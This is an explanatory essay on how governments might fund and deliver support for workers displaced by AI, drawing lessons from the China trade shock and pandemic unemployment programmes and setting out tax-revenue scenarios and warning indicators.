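The United States lost about 1.5 to 2 million jobs to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, according to estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an *Economist* leader reprinted in Hindustan Times, notes that about as many Americans lose their jobs in a typical month. But the losses from imports fell heavily on particular factory towns, where laid-off workers had few other employers to turn to.

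In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $549 per adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person. Transfers replaced roughly a tenth of the loss. Much of the increase went on medical and retirement benefits. Disability payments rose by about $8 per person, and payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, rose by about 23 cents.

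Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and longer income support, but workers first had to petition the Labor Department and show that foreign trade had contributed to their job losses. The imagined firm's thousand workers could probably pass a similar test for AI, but a graduate who was never hired couldn't, because they would have no job loss to attribute to it.

Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped the people who did get in. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were still earning somewhat less than similar workers after four years, partly because they had spent time in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. His comparison is more convincing because chance decided which investigator they got. He found that approved workers earned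 about $50,000 more over ten years, which suggests that the programme's main failure was how few people it reached. The programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

The pandemic shows how much faster a government can move. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, who don't normally qualify. Applicants had to meet fairly loose conditions, but they didn't have to prove that the virus had cost them their job. The Treasury began depositing separate relief payments in bank accounts within about three weeks. Poverty fell in 2020 by the federal measure that counts government benefits, even though millions of people were out of work.

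State unemployment offices still struggled. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't easily calculate a percentage of each person's wages. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. By the early summer of 2020, only about half of new claimants got their first payment within three weeks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion. The same offices would have to handle a wave of AI layoffs, so updating their computers now would be worthwhile even if those layoffs never come.

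The pandemic programmes also ended in September 2021. Politicians of both parties had supported them believing the emergency would pass, and it is much less clear that they would vote for the same payments every year.

Even the permanent system is designed for temporary rises in unemployment. American states can offer extra weeks of benefits when unemployment is high, but the usual rules also require the rate to be clearly higher than it was in the previous two years. Suppose AI raises a state's unemployment rate from 4 to 8 per cent and it stays there. By the third year the rate is no higher than in the previous two, so the extra weeks can stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen. Congress temporarily loosened this rule when unemployment stayed high after the 2008 financial crisis. Loosening it permanently would cost nothing unless unemployment stayed high for years.

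### Where the money would come from

AI could reduce tax revenue as a share of output by shifting income from wages to capital, if capital is taxed at a lower rate. In a hypothetical country, wages make up 60 per cent of output, and capital income, such as profits and rent, makes up the other 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 18 plus 6, or 24 per cent of output. If AI cuts the wage share to 30 per cent and the capital share rises to 70, the government collects 9 plus 10.5, or 19.5 per cent of output.

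It may still end up with more money, because AI could make the economy bigger. If output grows by more than about 23 per cent, 19.5 per cent of the new total is worth more than 24 per cent of the old one.

But the government would also have more people to support. Suppose it keeps its other spending the same and replaces half of the fall in total wages. Output would then have to grow by about 57 per cent for revenue to cover its spending. If output started at 100 and total wages at 60, output would rise to 157 and wages would fall to 47. The payments would cost 6.5, and revenue of 30.5 would just cover them and the original spending of 24.

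The government could instead raise the tax on capital income. With no growth, a rate of about 21.4 per cent would bring revenue back to 24. That rate is well within the range countries already charge, so a government that can tax profits needn't run short of revenue when the wage share falls.

Many governments could not cope with mass job loss. Suppose 20 of the 70 units of capital income go to foreign AI companies that the country can't tax. Revenue falls to 16.5 per cent of output, and the economy has to grow by about 45 per cent to keep revenue where it was. Without that growth, the government would have to tax the remaining 50 units at 30 per cent to make up the difference, which would give the owners of that capital a reason to leave as well. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is in a much better position than a country that only buys their services.

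In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood look for taxes that would still work as labour income shrinks. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue. One advantage of these taxes is that they are collected where the buyer lives. If a household pays a foreign AI company £100 plus a 20 per cent sales tax, the household's own government gets £20 wherever the company reports its profit. Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of their income, but a government can more than offset this by paying the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts.

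In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and also use up a growing share of it, for instance by building more data centres. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to fund everything. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AI systems themselves as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Higher taxes now slow growth and leave less to tax later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present.

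In an editorial, the Hindustan Times favours taxes on land, natural resources and profits above a normal return. Land can't move abroad, and a company that makes unusually large profits in a particular market has a reason to stay there even after paying the tax. It adds that countries without AI giants will have to rely on taxes, since they can't take shares in foreign companies. These taxes are useful with or without AI, but governments would still have to work out where an AI company really earned its profit, which they have argued about with ordinary multinationals for decades.

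### How many jobs and how fast

According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. These workers would lose their present jobs, but the bank expects many to find others. The strain on unemployment offices would depend on how quickly people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones.

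| How quickly 15 million people lose their jobs | Out of work at any time if each search takes three months | Out of work at any time if each search takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over ten years | 375,000 | 1.5 million |
| Evenly over two years | 1.9 million | 7.5 million |

The first figure would barely show in national statistics. The last figure, about 4.5 per cent of the workforce, would roughly double the present unemployment rate of around 4 per cent, even though the same number of people lose their jobs in both cases.

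Early signs suggest that job searches may get longer. NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI?* reports that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find new ones, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. But the survey behind these figures had no question about whether AI caused the job loss. According to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, Goldman scored workers by their occupation's exposure, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position, then classed the top 30 per cent as probably displaced by AI. Some of them may have lost their jobs because their industries were doing badly.

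A recession could also concentrate AI job losses in a shorter period, just when unemployment offices are busiest. Goldman warns that firms short of customers may automate faster to save money, as they did in earlier downturns. The German managers' answers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* fit this. Among firms with falling revenue that expected it to fall further, 42 per cent thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, against 28.5 per cent of firms with more ordinary results.

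Economists' scenarios for job losses from AI differ widely. In one, by Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, AI leaves 3 million Americans out of work at any given time, about 2 per cent of the labour force. Elmendorf told Harvard Gazette that he expected significant losses over the next couple of decades but thought most people would find new work. In Daron Acemoglu's worst case, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, US unemployment triples to about 12 per cent within ten years if governments and businesses do nothing. He worries most about automation reaching many industries at once. Elmendorf says today's figures have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. The economists in NPR's report disagreed about AI's present effects, but all agreed that a major change in employment was under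 way.

In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that we should expect people to keep finding work. They say that human wants have no limit and that people have never been good at imagining future jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2050 is weak evidence that work will run out. They accept that AI might be different this time, but say that nobody knows, and that the start of permanent mass displacement would look much like the ordinary upheaval of an industrial revolution.

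They ask how people will use scarce computing power. Suppose an hour on a powerful computer is worth $1,000 in drug research or $50 in bookkeeping, and a person can do $30 of bookkeeping in an hour. While there is enough drug research to keep every computer busy, it makes sense for people to do the bookkeeping, even though computers are better at both jobs. Once there are more computers than drug research can use, the spare ones can do bookkeeping, and the bookkeeper has to compete with them on price. People could therefore have plenty of work for years and then see their wages fall quickly. The leader from *The Economist* similarly says that there may still be jobs, but nothing guarantees what they pay.

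Leicht and Ball warn especially against freezing today's labour market, whether by banning automation in existing jobs, requiring official reviews before layoffs or guaranteeing employment. They cite research linking Europe's strong job protections to less innovation and fewer new firms. That is a good reason to protect workers' incomes instead of particular jobs, but it weakens if new jobs aren't coming, because the point of letting workers go is to free them for more useful work elsewhere. Leicht and Ball also worry that badly designed subsidies could leave people passive. But they ask whether a safety net will give displaced workers time to find a new place in the economy, so their optimism doesn't rule out government action.

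### Having the money and spending it

A government may lack the money to support workers who lose their jobs, or it may lack reasons to spend it, and the two problems need different solutions. The invented country whose AI profits go abroad may want to support its workers but not have the money, in which case growth or a better tax would help. If output had doubled instead, the government would have the money, but a legislature would still have to vote for the payments.

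The United States gained cheaper goods from the China shock and could have afforded to give displaced workers far more help than it did. If all 2 million of them had earned $50,000, replacing their full pay would have cost $100 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of US output at the time. The country spent much more, and quickly, during the pandemic, when almost everyone felt threatened. So the compensation economists assume when they recommend taxes and transfers seems most likely when losses are sudden and widespread, and least likely when they fall on a few places over several years.

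Office workers may do better than factory workers did. According to the leader in *The Economist*, they will probably have more political influence, and even a small number of layoffs could cause a backlash. But that influence might not last, because if gradual disempowerment happened, a government could grow richer while depending less on the people it was supposed to support. A forecast of revenue alone would miss this, because the tax example doesn't cover a government that can afford to support people but chooses not to.

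The leader therefore calls for governments to tax concentrated profits before their owners become too powerful, and says waiting for conclusive evidence would mean acting too late. Leicht and Ball think policymakers who have only just begun to take AI seriously are too quick to assume that human labour is doomed. Extra benefits that last as long as unemployment stays high make sense on both views, because they would cost little if unemployment stayed low. A permanent income for everyone is harder to justify on present evidence, since it would be very expensive if most people kept their jobs.

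### Signs that institutions are failing

The clearest warning would be long-term unemployment rising while support reached fewer people. Suppose 7 million people are unemployed and 2 million of them receive benefits. Two years later 9 million are unemployed, but many have used up their benefits and only 1.8 million receive them. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits has fallen from 29 to 20 per cent, even though the drop in claims would look like an improvement to a minister who tracked nothing else.

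Other signs would show up in figures that governments already collect:

- *Fewer displaced workers find new jobs.* According to NDTV Profit, of the Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, 72.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, but only 57.3 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. A clear fall in the next survey would be worrying, especially if the new jobs also paid less.
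- *Young people never get started.* The share of people in their early twenties who have work would show this, whereas the unemployment rate and the number of benefit claims would miss many of them.
- *People move onto other benefits.* If disability claims and early retirement rise in places with many AI-exposed jobs, as they did in places hit by Chinese imports, the programmes meant for laid-off workers aren't reaching them.
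- *First payments arrive late.* Offices that take two months to pay in a mild downturn would do worse in a large one.
- *Profits grow but tax revenue doesn't.* This would suggest that AI income is going to places or kinds of owner that the tax system can't reach.

Announced layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. IBTimes UK reports that US employers blamed AI for 120,136 planned job cuts between January and September 2026, about 21 per cent of the total, but for only 9 per cent of the cuts announced in September. The count also leaves out people whom employers decided not to hire.

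A shortage of political will would look different from a shortage of money. If tax revenue fell and benefits shrank with it, the government might be unable to pay. If revenue per person rose for several years while long-term unemployment grew, and the legislature still let benefits expire, that would suggest a lack of political will. In that case, better forecasts and new taxes wouldn't help the people who had lost their jobs.
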